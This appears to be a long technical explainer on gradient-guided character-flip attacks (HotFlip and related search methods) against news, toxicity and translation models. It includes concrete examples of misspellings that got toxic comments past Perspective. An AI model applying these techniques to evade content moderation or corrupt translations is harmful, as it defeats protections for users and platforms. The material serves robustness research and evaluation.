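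GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST, a search method that uses no gradients, on 56.4% of 486 latents. GCG did best on latents in early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. More of the network lies between the input and a late-layer latent, so the slope is more likely to change during a replacement. That could explain why GCG did worse in later layers, but the two methods also differ in how they build prompts and how many candidates they test, so the comparison cannot isolate the gradient's contribution.

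## Combining edits by one-shot, greedy and beam search

Fooling a model often takes several edits, but a gradient estimates the effects of edits only for the text on which it was computed. After "mood" becomes "mooP", every other edit in the sentence has a slightly different effect, so the old scores are out of date. An attacker can apply many edits at once despite this, recompute the gradient after each edit, or develop several partly edited texts in parallel.

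### One-shot

The fastest procedure uses a single gradient for all the edits. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to produce attacked texts quickly while training a classifier:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the original text.
2. Score every flip, keeping only the best one at each position.
3. Take the r flips with the highest scores, where r is the budget.
4. Apply them all at once.

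In their translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues spread the edits evenly over the words:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the original text.
2. Find the best-scoring edit within each word.
3. Apply all these edits at once.

This version doesn't have to sort the scores for the whole text, which saves some time. Its budget is the number of words.

Both versions ignore how edits affect each other. If v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for two edits, the second-order part of the change in loss includes the term v₁ᵀQv₂, where Q is again the table of second derivatives. Suppose the two edits score 0.8 and 0.6 and this term is −0.5. One-shot predicts a total rise of 1.4, but the interaction alone reduces that to 0.9. Edits to the same word seem likely to interact negatively, because a second typo adds little once the first has made the word unrecognisable. Allowing only one edit per word avoids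 this case, though edits to different words can also interact.

### Greedy search

Greedy search makes one edit at a time:

1. Run a forward pass on the current text, and stop if the model already makes the desired error.
2. Run a backward pass and score every allowed edit.
3. Apply the edit with the highest score.
4. Return to step 1, unless the budget is used up.

After the first edit, the gradient is approximately ∇J(x) + Qv₁, so the second edit's new score is its old score plus v₁ᵀQv₂. In the example, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the attacker will probably find a better edit elsewhere. Greedy search therefore accounts for the interactions that one-shot misses, but it requires one forward and one backward pass per edit.

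However, greedy search never revises a choice, so it misses a much more damaging pair of edits if that pair starts with the edit that scored second-highest.

### Beam search over edits

Beam search keeps the b best partly edited texts, where b is the width of the beam:

1. Start with a beam that contains only the original text.
2. Run a forward pass on each text in the beam, and stop if one of them produces the desired error.
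3. Run a backward pass on each text and score all its possible edits.
4. Give each resulting text a score that reflects all the edits made so far.
5. Keep the b texts with the highest scores as the new beam.
6. Return to step 2, unless the budget is used up.

With a beam of 10 and the 200-character text from earlier, step 4 ranks about 138,000 candidates using only arithmetic. Greedy search is the same procedure with a beam of one.

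The two attack papers differ in how they compute the score in step 4. Let x₀ be the original text, and let x₁ and x₂ be the texts after one and two edits. Let s₁ be the first-order estimate for the first edit, computed on x₀, s₂ the estimate for the second edit, computed on x₁, and s₃ the estimate for the third, computed on x₂. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues add up the estimates:

score = s₁ + s₂ + s₃

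In the translation paper, they add only the newest estimate to the true loss of the text before that edit:

score = J(x₂) + s₃

The second rule needs no extra computation because the attacker has already run a forward pass on x₂. It replaces the estimated effects of past edits with their actual effect, so only the newest edit contributes an error.

One-shot, greedy and beam search can lead to different attacks. Suppose the original text has a loss of 0.5 and the attacker is comparing two paths of three edits each.

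| | Start | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, estimated rise | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Path A, true loss afterwards | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Path B, estimated rise | | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Path B, true loss afterwards | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The edits on path A look good but have little effect, while the first two edits on path B have a larger effect than the gradient predicts. The scores at each step are as follows.

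| Ranking rule | Path | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of estimates | A | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sum of estimates | B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| True loss plus newest estimate | A | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| True loss plus newest estimate | B | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 | 2.0 + 0.7 = 2.7 |

Both rules rank A above B at the first edit, so a greedy search would drop B immediately. If the beam has room for both, the rule based on true loss moves B ahead at the second edit, while the sum of estimates still ranks A first at the third. If only one can stay in the beam at that point, the sum of estimates keeps a text whose correct category has a probability of 27%, while the rule based on true loss keeps one where that probability is 9%. With four categories, 9% guarantees an error, since at least one of the other three must have more than 30%.

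Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the rule based on true loss performed better, though they give no figures. The result is plausible because the estimates are imprecise, and there is little reason to use the older rule. For greedy search, the choice of rule makes no difference because all the candidates come from the same text and share the same history.

### What each search costs

HotFlip's classifier attack used a beam of 10 and a budget of 10% of the characters, or 20 edits in a text of 200. The beam search needs b forward passes and b backward passes for each edit, which gives

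10 × 20 = 200

of each. The exact number is slightly lower, because the first step has only one text to process. An attacker who instead runs the model on every possible change, with an alphabet of 70, needs

10 × 20 × 200 × 70 = 2,800,000

forward passes.

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy, using gradients | 20 | 20 |
| Beam of 10, using gradients | 200 | 200 |
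| Greedy, testing every change | 280,000 | 0 |
| Beam of 10, testing every change | 2,800,000 | 0 |

Testing every change would take about 47 minutes per text at a thousand forward passes per second. HotFlip's classifier experiment attacked 760 news items. If each had 200 characters and used the whole budget, the exact search would take about 25 days. The gradient search would take about eight minutes, assuming a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

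Most attacks stop well before these limits. In their translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues used greedy search to remove a chosen word from a translation. For German, they report 1,900 queries to the model, compared with 7,800 for random edits. These are probably totals for the test set of about 1,100 sentences, since the successful gradient attacks changed only 1.9 characters on average. The two attacks took about the same time, because the gradient attack also required backward passes and sorting the scores.

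### Rescoring a shortlist

Rescoring is a compromise between relying on the gradient alone and testing every change. The attacker uses the gradient to shortlist the k most promising edits, runs the model on each, and applies the one that actually raises the loss most.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, replaced subword tokens rather than characters to create passages that a search engine would wrongly return for many queries. The token ranked first by gradient was the best replacement only 9% of the time, but the top ten included the best one 58% of the time. Running the model on all ten candidates therefore greatly improves the chance of finding the best token.

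*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) describes attacks on imitation copies of commercial translators that rescored the top 50 tokens at each position. It describes a large k, "at least 10", as critical to strong results. For characters, 50 candidates per position would be excessive, because each position has only 69 possible flips, so a single shortlist for the whole text makes more sense. With k = 50, a greedy search of 20 edits then needs 1,000 extra forward passes, and a beam search of width 10 needs 10,000. That is still 280 times fewer than testing every change. If the attacker ranks the beam by the results of rescoring, the path scores contain no estimates, and the attacker no longer has to choose between the two ranking rules.

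A shortlist should also cover enough positions. Su and colleagues describe a common version of HotFlip that picks one position at random and tests the 150 top-ranked tokens there. They instead tested the top five tokens at each of 30 positions, which requires the same number of forward passes. If none helped, they tested the next five at each position. Against one retrieval model, this raised the share of queries that returned the planted passage by 15 to 17 percentage points. That is a large gain for a search that tests no more candidates per step, but it comes from the whole change of method, including the move to lower-ranked tokens, and not only from covering more positions.

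Abad Rocamora and colleagues have no character gradients, so they shortlist positions by testing them. For a 200-character text, their method places a test character in each of 401 slots in turn and keeps the 20 slots where it raises the loss most. It then tries every character in those slots, which takes about 1,400 more forward passes per edit. A faster version keeps only the best slot. On news items, the full version fooled a classifier 98.5% of the time with 3.7 edits on average, and the faster one 95.9% of the time with 4.9 edits. Careful greedy search can therefore work very well without a beam if the attacker can run about 1,800 forward passes per edit.

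Some recent systems combine all these ideas. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) search for sentences that are hard to translate, to build tougher tests for translation models. Their beam holds 50 texts. At each step, they use gradients to shortlist 200 token replacements, sample 64 edited versions of every text in the beam, and run the roughly 3,200 candidates through the scoring models. They also add 15 randomly chosen candidates to the beam to keep it from narrowing too early to one type of text.

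### Budgets and the real-word rule

Without a limit on edits, an attacker could replace the whole text. Ebrahimi and colleagues raised the limit from 10% of the characters to 20% for attacks that remove or replace a word in a translation. A 200-character text could then receive 40 edits, which would make it hard to read. But a typical successful attack can use far fewer edits than the limit allows. Removing a word from a German-to-English translation took an average of 1.9 character edits. A report of an attack should therefore give the average number of edits as well as the limit.

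Percentage budgets also allow more edits in longer texts. At 10%, a 44-character sentence gets four edits, while a long article could get hundreds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead set a fixed limit of 10 edits, or 20 for news items, which were longer than their other texts.

Both attack papers also reject any edit that turns a word into another word in the vocabulary. In the translation paper's example, one flip turns the German "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked). A model that then outputs "nude" has translated its input correctly, so the edit has changed the meaning of the sentence without exposing a fault. The attacker goes down the ranked list and skips every edit that produces a word in the vocabulary, which takes a table lookup and no run of the model.

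If a one-shot attack can edit a word more than once, the attacker has to check the finished word as well as the separate edits. Flipping one letter of "trial" can give "tribl" or "triae", neither of which is a word, but both flips together give "tribe".

The rule can also fail when the vocabulary is incomplete. One edit listed in HotFlip turns "ships" into "hips", presumably because "hips" was missing from the word list. A tester can reduce this problem by using a full dictionary, but no dictionary contains every name and abbreviation.

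Other researchers have imposed stricter limits on the attacker. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five from earlier work on defences. The attacker may not edit a word twice, change its first letter, change its last letter, edit words of fewer than four characters, or use anything except lowercase English letters. Against one defence, which gives similarly spelled words the same representation, their attack succeeded on 0.96% of texts under all five limits. When they lifted only the restriction to lowercase letters, it succeeded on 98.09%. A measure of a model's resistance to attack therefore means little without a list of the edits the attacker was allowed.

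### Choosing a search

Gil and colleagues compared several search methods on their character-level toxicity classifier. The table shows how many flips each method needed to change the label of a toxic comment. The third column excludes the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities. The times are calculated from the relative speeds they reported for a single graphics card.

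| Search | Flips, all comments | Flips, without repeated profanities | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| Beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| Beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| Beam of 3 with rescoring | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

On most comments, greedy search did almost as well as beam search. Nearly all its disadvantage came from comments with repeated profanities, where, judging from the averages, it needed about 79 flips and the beam of 5 about 18. Perhaps no single flip makes much difference to such a comment while the other profanities remain, which would make the gradient a poor guide to which flip to choose. The beam of 5 took only slightly longer than greedy search because it finished in fewer steps. Doubling the beam to 10 doubled the time and saved almost no flips.

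Rescoring saved more flips than widening the beam. It needed 1.3 fewer flips than the beam of 10, a difference close to the one extra flip that the gradient method needed in the comparison on the HotFlip poster by Ebrahimi and colleagues, although the models and texts were different.

Wider beams also bring modest gains when the attacker tests every change exactly. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. In one test on Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeded 93.2% of the time with an average of 3,668 queries, while a beam of 8 succeeded 95.6% of the time with an average of 19,810. They recommend beam search when time allows, but for long texts or tight schedules they prefer to rank the words by importance once and edit them in that order.

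For character edits, one-shot suits jobs that need many attacked texts, especially training. It is also good enough when any damage to a translation will do. Greedy search is a sensible first test of a classifier because it takes little compute and usually finds short attacks. A beam of about 5 is worth using when greedy search fails or the goal is difficult, such as forcing a particular word into a translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose that width for that purpose. In HotFlip's classifier experiment, greedy search was especially weak at making the classifier confident in its wrong answer, which is another reason to use a beam. To find the fewest edits that fool a model, the attacker should rescore.

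### How a failed search shows

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) developed checks that help tell these apart. They tested the checks on image, audio and malware models, but several need only small changes to apply to text.

The simplest check is to look for gradients that are exactly zero, which give every edit the same score. Another is to see whether an earlier step succeeded. Pintor and colleagues found that attacks in four widely used software libraries returned the last input they tried, even if a previous one had fooled the model. A text attack that always uses its whole budget can have the same flaw, so it should save the best text found at any step.

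They also check whether the loss was still improving when the attack ended. With text, the budget fixes the number of edits, so a tester should instead repeat the search with a wider beam or a longer shortlist. If many more attacks then succeed within the same budget, the first result mostly reflected a weak search rather than a robust model. The tester can also remove the budget. Unlimited edits can turn the original into a text that the classifier puts in another category, so if the attack still fails, the search must be at fault. Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the model is robust, since a better attack might still succeed.

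In beam search, the beam can fill up with near-copies. The ten best texts may all share the same first edits, or even contain identical edits made in a different order. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, required each text derived from the same parent to change it in a different place. They also widened the beam from 10 to 100. On a model that classifies film reviews, HotFlip's failure rate fell from 37.0% to 7.1%, while the average number of queries rose from 65 to 305. Because they made both changes together, the figures don't show how much each contributed, though they say the rule about different places helped substantially. Their attack replaced subword tokens, and a beam of 10 may be less restrictive for character edits with an alphabet of 70.

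A search can also cycle, for example by changing a letter and then changing it back. Kalikman and colleagues prevent this by freezing any position changed in the previous two steps. Su and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a search that picks positions at random keeps testing the same candidates until its time runs out because none at any position improves the loss. Both problems are easy to spot in a log of the edits tried at each step.

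Sometimes the tester has run a different attack. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, includes a ready-made version of HotFlip with a beam of 10. It reproduces the word-level attack from the last part of the HotFlip paper. That attack replaces at most two words with similar ones, so its results don't measure how a model handles changed letters.

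## Attacks on news and toxicity classifiers

Ebrahimi and colleagues first tested HotFlip on AG News, a collection of short news items in four equal-sized categories: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. It has 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing. Other researchers later used the method against toxic comment classifiers, which some users have an obvious reason to evade.

### The news experiment

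The target was a CharCNN-LSTM with 1,000 filters, each six characters wide, and two recurrent layers of 500 units. It misclassified 8.27% of the unaltered AG News test items. This was better than the result of a very deep convolutional network that had set records on some benchmarks.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set, using a beam size of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose a wrong category with confidence at or above a threshold, which they varied. High confidence matters because a publisher might send uncertain items to a human editor, who would catch the error. Even at a threshold of 0.9, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the items.

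They do not state whether they left out items that the classifier already got wrong, but this makes little difference. Even if all of those had counted as successes, the attack would still have fooled the classifier on at least 89% of the items it had classified correctly.

At a required confidence of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character item. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. Insertions and deletions were hardly necessary, since in a separate test on all 7,600 items, with flips only and no required confidence, the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time.

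Some items needed only one flip. The paper opens with two of them, the Soweto item and one about the British politician Gordon Brown:

| Flip | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "mood" to "mooP" | World, 57% | Science/Technology, 95% |
| "opposition" to "oBposition" | World, 75% | Business, 94% |

These are favourable cases for the attacker. The classifier was not very confident in its original label for either item, especially the first, and the average attack needed several more edits. Even so, a single odd letter made it 94% or 95% confident in a wrong label, more confident than it had been in the right one.

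### Attacks without the gradient

For comparison, Ebrahimi and colleagues built a black-box attacker called Key\*. It tries random character changes, runs the classifier on the results and builds up its edits greedily. They based it on Belinkov and Bisk's keyboard typos but let it use any character in the alphabet, not only neighbouring keys. As they expected, the gradient-guided attack succeeded more often than Key\*.

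Key\* is a weak baseline, though, because it uses many of its queries on letters that have little effect on the classifier. An attacker without the weights can do much better by first finding out which letters matter. The main attack, HotFlip, also had a beam of 10 as well as the gradient, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradient alone helped.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, describe a more systematic black-box method. Their Greedy Attack has two stages:

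1. Blank out each character in turn, run the classifier, and pick the *k* positions where this does most to change its answer.
2. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet and keep the most damaging one.

For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 69 and five edits, this takes

200 + 5 × 69 = 545

runs of the classifier, far fewer than the 69,000 or so needed to test every flip at each step. HotFlip with a beam of 10 would need about 50 forward and 50 backward passes for five edits.

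Yang and colleagues attacked the character-level convolutional network of Zhang and colleagues, which classified 90.09% of AG News test items correctly. They measured accuracy after the attack as agreement with the network's original answers. Changing five characters reduced this accuracy to no better than random guessing, which is 25% with four categories. The attack therefore changed the answer on about three quarters of the items.

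That figure can't be compared directly with HotFlip's 90%, because the two attacks used different networks, budgets and definitions of success. Greedy Attack was also allowed to produce real words or make a word unrecognizable. In one item, about the radio host Howard Stern, it changed five characters, turning "Sirius" into "Skrius", "Shock" into "Shopk" and "satellite" into "satihlhte", and the classifier's label changed from Business to World. A reader can probably work these words out. In a sports item, it turned one short word into "sx\\\\\\", which nobody could read without the context.

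Greedy Attack could be even stronger. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that it considers no insertions and ranks the positions only once, although each edit can change which positions matter. The choice of search makes a large difference to black-box attacks. In their tests on a news classifier built on BERT, a language model that reads subword tokens, their own method succeeded 98.5% of the time, while an older method called DeepWordBug succeeded 60.5% of the time with an average of 11.8 edits. DeepWordBug finds the important words and puts random typos in them, whereas their method also chooses the letters carefully.

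Knowing the weights greatly reduces the computation an attack needs, but keeping them secret does not protect a classifier if an attacker can send it several hundred queries per text. Secrecy helps more when the service limits queries or returns categories without probabilities, because both stages of Greedy Attack rely on small changes in probability.

### Whether people can still read the news

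An attack is interesting only if the altered text still belongs in its original category. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with 600 news items that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each category. They altered half of the items so that the classifier mislabelled every altered one. At least three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then labelled each item.

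The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of 1.78 percentage points. With roughly 900 judgements on each half, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but the true drop could also be as large as four or five points. Even a drop that large would be far smaller than the effect on the classifier, which failed on all 300 altered items.

An earlier version of the paper reports that at least one worker chose the correct category for 98.3% of the clean items and 98% of the altered ones. But the share that all three workers labelled correctly was 7.95 percentage points lower for the altered items. The edits seem to have made some items harder to classify, a difference the median does not show.

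Yang and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested Gumbel Attack, a faster relative of Greedy Attack that uses a trained network to choose the edits. With ten characters changed in each news item, human accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.2%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that their edits "rarely alter the meaning of a sentence", but their study supports only the narrower claim that people can usually still tell what a news item is about. Sorting items into four broad topics is a coarse test of meaning, because a reader can place a story about soldiers at a court hearing under World even if a name, a date or the word "not" has become unreadable. To test meaning, the workers would have had to restore the original words or answer questions about the details. The study also did not test whether people noticed the edits, and a capital letter in the middle of "oBposition" is easy to notice.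 The narrower claim is enough to show that an attack on a topic classifier left the correct label unchanged, but it would not be enough for an attack on a translation model, where a single word matters.

### Why letters are easier to attack than words

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the gradient to replace whole words, in an attack on a convolutional network that reads words and labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A free choice of words would make the attack meaningless, since changing "good" to "bad" should change the label. They therefore set three constraints:

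1. The embeddings of the two words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, which means that they point in nearly the same direction.
2. Both words must be the same part of speech.
3. The attacker may not replace stop words, such as "the" or "of", or swap one form of a word for another, such as "run" for "runs".

Under these rules, the attack produced only 41 examples with one or two replaced words, 2% of the test sentences that the network had labelled correctly. In one of them, changing "good" to "terrific" in a sentence that mocks a film's title changed the label. The replacement makes the praise stronger, but the sentence as a whole is still an insult. In the earlier version of the paper, five workers compared each altered sentence with its original, and at least four of them agreed that the meaning was unchanged in 32 of the 41.

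The main difference is that the attacker has far more character flips to choose from than word replacements. With an alphabet of 70 characters, an eight-letter word has 8 × 69 = 552 possible flips. Nearly all of them produce non-words, but a reader can usually still recover the original word. Few words have more than a handful of replacements that pass all three constraints.

Word-level and character-aware models also treat misspellings differently. A word-level model maps nearly all of the 552 misspellings to the same "unknown" word, so a flip can do little more than hide the original word. In the earlier version of the paper, letting the attacker replace one word per sentence with a readable misspelling raised the success rate from 2% to 22.1%. Against a character-aware model, the attacker can also search for a misspelling that the model treats as an unrelated word.

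However, the contrast between 98% for letters and 2% for words exaggerates the difference, because the two experiments used different tasks, models and budgets, and the 2% depends heavily on the strict constraints. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) used gradients to replace tokens in toxic and harmless comments under looser constraints. Their attack on four classifiers built on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, succeeded on 32.6% to 69.1% of the comments, depending on the classifier. They also report that accuracy fell to nearly zero, but that figure seems to cover only the comments on which the attack had already succeeded.

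Looser rules make it harder to claim that the text keeps its meaning. One of their attacks changed the start of "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" to "your terms". The comment is still an insult, so the classifier was wrong to pass it, but its meaning has changed slightly. Yang and colleagues' human tests also suggest this problem. Human accuracy fell by 7.5 points when Gumbel Attack replaced two words in film reviews, compared with 2.1 points when ten characters were changed in news texts. The task may explain part of that gap, because one word can decide whether a review sounds positive but rarely determines the topic of a news text.

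### A network that imitates HotFlip

HotFlip repeats its search for each new text and needs the weights of the model it attacks. Gil and colleagues addressed both problems in White-to-Black by training a second network to predict which flip HotFlip would choose. Training a network to reproduce another system's behaviour is called distillation.

They first trained their own toxicity classifier, a recurrent network that reads characters, on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, 9.5% of them labeled toxic. Alphabet had released the comments for a public competition, and the classifier was about as accurate as the best entries. They then used HotFlip to attack the classifier with 13,815 toxic comments, editing each one until the classifier gave it a toxicity probability below 15%.

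Each flip became a training example, so a comment that needed three flips gave three examples. If HotFlip changed "die" to "dke", the input was the comment before the flip, and the correct answer was the position of the "i" together with the new letter "k". This produced between 46,000 and 64,000 examples, depending on the search method.

The imitating network reads the comment with a bidirectional LSTM. At each position, one small network scores how useful it would be to change the character, and another scores 96 possible replacements. The attacker makes the best replacement at the highest-scoring position, then runs the network again on the new text if more flips are needed. No step uses a gradient or queries the classifier under attack.

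Gil and colleagues trained three versions, each on a different HotFlip search, and compared them with two simple attacks on the same classifier. The table gives the average number of flips needed to change a toxic comment's label.

| Attack | Flips, all comments | Flips, without repeated profanities |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a beam of 5 | 8.6 | 2.30 |
| Imitation of a beam of 10 | 7.5 | 2.27 |
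| Imitation of a beam of 3 with rescoring | 5.05 | 1.88 |
| Random position, random character | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| Position with most attention, random character | 70.6 | 36.09 |

On ordinary comments, HotFlip with a beam of 10 needed 2.16 flips and the rescoring search needed 1.66. The best imitation, which had learned from the rescoring search, needed slightly more than 1.66. On comments full of repeated profanities, all three imitations fell further behind the searches they copied.

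The random attack needed more than ten times as many flips as the imitations on ordinary comments. This comparison tests guided edits much better than most random baselines do because it measures the same outcome on the same comments. The classifier's attention layer gives each position a weight in its decision, but the last row shows that, surprisingly, targeting the position with the most weight worked worse than choosing at random. Perhaps the same position kept the most weight after each flip, so the attack wasted its edits there.

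Each flip took 12 milliseconds, so the best imitation needed about 0.06 seconds per comment. That is 19 times as fast as HotFlip with a beam of 5 and 39 times as fast as with a beam of 10. These figures leave out the time spent running HotFlip on the 13,815 training comments and training the network. An attacker would have to process roughly another 14,000 comments before the imitation saved any time overall. More importantly, the imitation can produce attacks on a model whose weights the attacker has never seen.

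### The test on Perspective

Gil and colleagues used the best imitation against Perspective, a service from Alphabet's subsidiary Jigsaw that returned the probability that a comment was toxic. They counted a comment as toxic above 0.7, non-toxic below 0.3 and uncertain in between. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier's toxicity probability fell below 0.5, then submitted them to Perspective.

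The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67 after an average of 5.0 flips per comment. The label changed from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic for 42% of the comments. In examples from another version of the imitation, changing "This article sucks" to "This article xuxks" lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.22, and changing "die" to "dke" in "to be driven away and die" lowered it from 0.82 to 0.32.

The 42% includes comments that Perspective only became unsure about, and a site that sent those to human moderators would still have caught them. But the attack never used Perspective's scores to improve its edits. An attacker who kept changing letters until Perspective gave a low score would probably have succeeded more often. The choice of training data also helped, since Gil and colleagues deliberately used comments similar to those they expected the target had been trained on. The attack might transfer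 less well to a service with very different training data.

The edits hardly affected human readers. Five annotators judged each of 150 comments, and they called 89.8% of the unaltered toxic comments toxic, compared with 87.6% of the altered ones. The altered comments came from the attack that imitates a beam search of width 5, not the version used against Perspective, but the drop is close to those in the news studies.

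The test had no random control on Perspective, so it does not show how much the learned choice of letters contributed there. Perspective was already known to be easy to fool. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 test by Hosseini and others in which adding spaces or dots between letters drastically changed its scores. Toxicity often depends on one or two offensive words, and a person can guess that misspelling them will help fool the classifier. A network that had learned only to find and misspell such words would do fairly well.

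Jigsaw later developed a new model for Perspective that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested it on English comments after randomly replacing letters with lookalikes, such as "@" or "4" for "a". It outperformed the older Perspective model and two multilingual subword models at every rate of replacement, although all of them got worse as the rate rose. Random replacements are a milder test than flips chosen to fool a model, so this doesn't show how the new model would have handled Gil and colleagues' attack. Jigsaw initially used the new model only for ten newly added languages and left the existing English service unchanged.

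Researchers can repeat the test only until 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically, including in research that evaluates language models. Any weakness to misspellings could therefore have affected published measurements as well as moderation, wherever the texts contained disguised insults.

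## Removing or replacing a chosen word in a translation

A wrong answer from a news classifier can do only limited damage because there are only four possible answers, but a translator can make many more kinds of mistakes, some far worse than others. In their translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that turning "good morning" into "attack them" is much worse than turning it into "fish bicycle". An attacker who only raises the total loss can't control which mistake results, so the researchers define two more attacks that focus on one word of the output.

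A controlled attack removes a chosen word from the translation. Removing "not", "joked" or "kidding" can reverse or distort the meaning of a sentence. The same method could protect privacy by making a name or another sensitive detail hard to translate. A targeted attack replaces the chosen word with another chosen word, so that "good morning" might become "good attack".

### Three losses and one way of scoring edits

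At each place in the translation, the decoder gives every word in its list a probability, which depends on the source text and on the words it has already written. Each output word has its own loss, computed from its probability as for a classifier, and the loss for the whole translation is the sum

J(x, y) = J(x, y₁) + J(x, y₂) + … + J(x, y_m)

where x is the source text and y₁ to y_m are the output words. Let y_t be the word the attacker wants to remove, and y_t′ the new word for the same place. The three attacks differ only in the quantity that the attacker tries to raise.

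| Attack | Quantity to raise | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | J(x, y) | Make the translation worse in any way |
| Controlled | J(x, y_t) | Make the chosen word improbable |
| Targeted | −J(x, y_t′) | Make the new word probable |

The minus sign in the last row means that the attacker lowers the loss of the new word. The backward pass starts from a different number, but it still gives a slope for every entry of every one-hot vector. A flip from a to b still scores g_i(b) − g_i(a), and the formulas for insertions, deletions and swaps also stay the same.

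Take an invented translation, "we need more time", in which the attacker wants to remove "time" or replace it with "money". Suppose that the gradient predicts these changes in loss for three possible flips:

| Flip | "we need more" | "time" | "money" in its place | Untargeted score | Controlled score | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +0.1 | 0.0 | **1.6** | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.2 | 1.1 | **0.9** | −0.2 |
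| C | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.7** |

Each attack picks a different flip. Flip A does the most damage overall but hardly affects "time". Flip B makes "time" much less probable, but it also makes "money" less probable, so some third word would become more probable. Only flip C makes "money" more probable.

Removing a word is easier than replacing it with a chosen one because any of the tens of thousands of other words may take its place. A targeted attack must make one particular word the most probable. This is guaranteed once that word's probability passes 50%, which corresponds to a loss below 0.69.

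Neither loss penalizes changes to the rest of the sentence. The controlled attack's loss measures only one output word, so an edit that removes "time" and also ruins "we need more" scores as well as one that removes only "time". The loss also applies to only one position in the output, so if the translator rearranges the sentence, the chosen word can disappear from that position and appear in another.

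### Why the attacker computes gradients with greedy decoding

A translator can choose its output in more than one way. With greedy decoding, it takes the most probable word at each place. With beam search, it keeps several partial translations and finally outputs the one with the highest total probability. (This is a search over output words, unlike the attacker's beam search over edits.)

Greedy decoding and beam search can give different translations. Suppose the first word is "the" with probability 0.6 or "a" with probability 0.4. The most likely next word is "man" after "the", with probability 0.4, and "person" after "a", with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding outputs "the man", with a total probability of 0.24, while beam search with a beam width of two outputs "a person", with a total probability of 0.36. An attacker who computed gradients to remove "man" would be targeting a word that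 isn't in the beam-search translation.

Getting correct gradients for a beam-search translator would require a decoder that lets gradients flow along the paths in the beam, which takes more computation. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead used greedy decoding for both the attacker and the translator under attack. They note that correct gradients matter most in targeted attacks, which aim for something more specific than breaking the output.

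The effect of untargeted edits doesn't depend much on the decoding method. In a separate experiment, gradients were computed with greedy decoding, but the edited German sentences were translated with a beam of four. The BLEU score still fell from 31.81 to 5.50. No such test was reported for controlled or targeted attacks, which could be more sensitive to the decoding method because they depend on a particular word.

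Even with greedy decoding, the gradient is computed with the earlier output words held fixed. If an edit changes the second word of the translation, the probabilities for the fifth word also change, but the first-order estimate omits this effect. The attacker can see the edit's full effect only by translating the edited sentence.

### Breaking the whole translation

The CharCNN-LSTM translators had attention, which lets the decoder weight the source words differently for each output word. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained them to translate into English using TED talk transcripts, with 235,000 sentence pairs for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech. Each test set had about 1,100 sentences. On clean text, with a beam size of four, the models scored 37.54 BLEU for French, 31.81 for German and 26.44 for Czech.

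The untargeted attack used the one-shot method, with one edit per word and only one type of edit at a time. A black-box attack made random edits of the same type. The table gives the resulting BLEU scores with greedy decoding. A lower score means more damage.

| Edit | French, gradient | French, random | German, gradient | German, random | Czech, gradient | Czech, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
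| Flip | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.31 | 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 | 6.30 | 6.62 |
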